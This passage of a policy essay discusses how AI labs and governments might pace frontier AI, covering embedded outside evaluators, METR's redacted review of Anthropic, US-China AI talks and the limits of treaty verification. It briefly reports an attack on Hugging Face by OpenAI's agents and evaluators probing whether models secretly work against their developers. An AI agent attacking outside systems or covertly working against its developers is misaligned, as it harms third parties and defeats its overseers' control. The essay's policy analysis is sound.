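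The companies have started with a simpler measure, which is access for outside evaluators. When Amodei called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic promised to give these evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells no frontier models, but it works as an evaluator and so has an interest in the practice. Its point about timing is still sound, and it also matters for pacing because hidden progress makes a common pace harder to keep, as Fudenberg and Koh found.

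On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

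METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November, illustrates the transparency trade-off. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR said they covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. McCandlish's reason is fair, but a rival that wants to know whether Anthropic is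 slowing down has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed making several of these practices law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists embedded evaluators, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Only someone inside the company could check that it was waiting. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He still rejects a full pause, while Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that people cannot control.

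Evaluators inside American companies may reassure competitors in California, but the Chinese government has less reason to trust a report by an American non-profit. The US government also learns nothing about Chinese developers from the agreements.

### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese text, which calls it the "AI Dialogue". On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed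 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips. China opposed the rules. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to EconoTimes (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

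Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as reporting a more specific understanding, that both leaders want humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. This is a good example of Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. No satellite can show whether an officer approved a strike or a program chose it, and neither army is likely to let the other read its targeting software. An incident channel is more practical because a government can use it without opening anything to inspection, but it carries only what the sender chooses to report.

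### Waiting for better tools

Several facts support the view that verification isn't ready. Nobody has a reliable record of the chips that already exist, and a year of fast progress could cut the number of hidden chips that a treaty could tolerate from 16,000 to 1,600. The best-described monitoring system for data centres rests on a few weeks of research. The superpowers had practised arms control for 15 years before they let inspectors live at each other's factory gates, and they still quarrelled over an X-ray machine. A government that relied on weak monitoring might slow down while its rival did not, and might watch its rival less carefully because it had a treaty. If cheating could win a decisive lead, one undetected violation could matter more than years of compliance.

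Yet the 1972 treaties also began with what existing monitoring could check. They left out warheads, which nobody could count, and still stopped the growth in launchers. An agreement that covers only very large runs would miss many dangerous models, but it would make the largest and fastest secret programmes harder to run. It would also give each side a more accurate picture of the other's programme than worst-case guesses do, and give inspectors the experience that sceptics rightly say they lack.

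How good the monitoring must be depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. If a state would gain 10 units by cheating successfully and lose 30 if caught, a 25% chance of being caught is enough to deter it (0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30). If it would gain 100, the chance has to be at least 77%. Partial monitoring can therefore support a modest agreement, such as one to report large training runs or delay them by a few weeks, even when it is far too weak to support a ban on superintelligence.

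A modest slowdown might not need an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not keep up by distilling American models and copying proven methods. If American companies released each new model six months later, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. The estimate is uncertain, and delaying releases does not slow internal development. But if the estimate is roughly right, the United States could start to slow down while relying only on its own intelligence about Chinese progress to warn it if the gap began to close.
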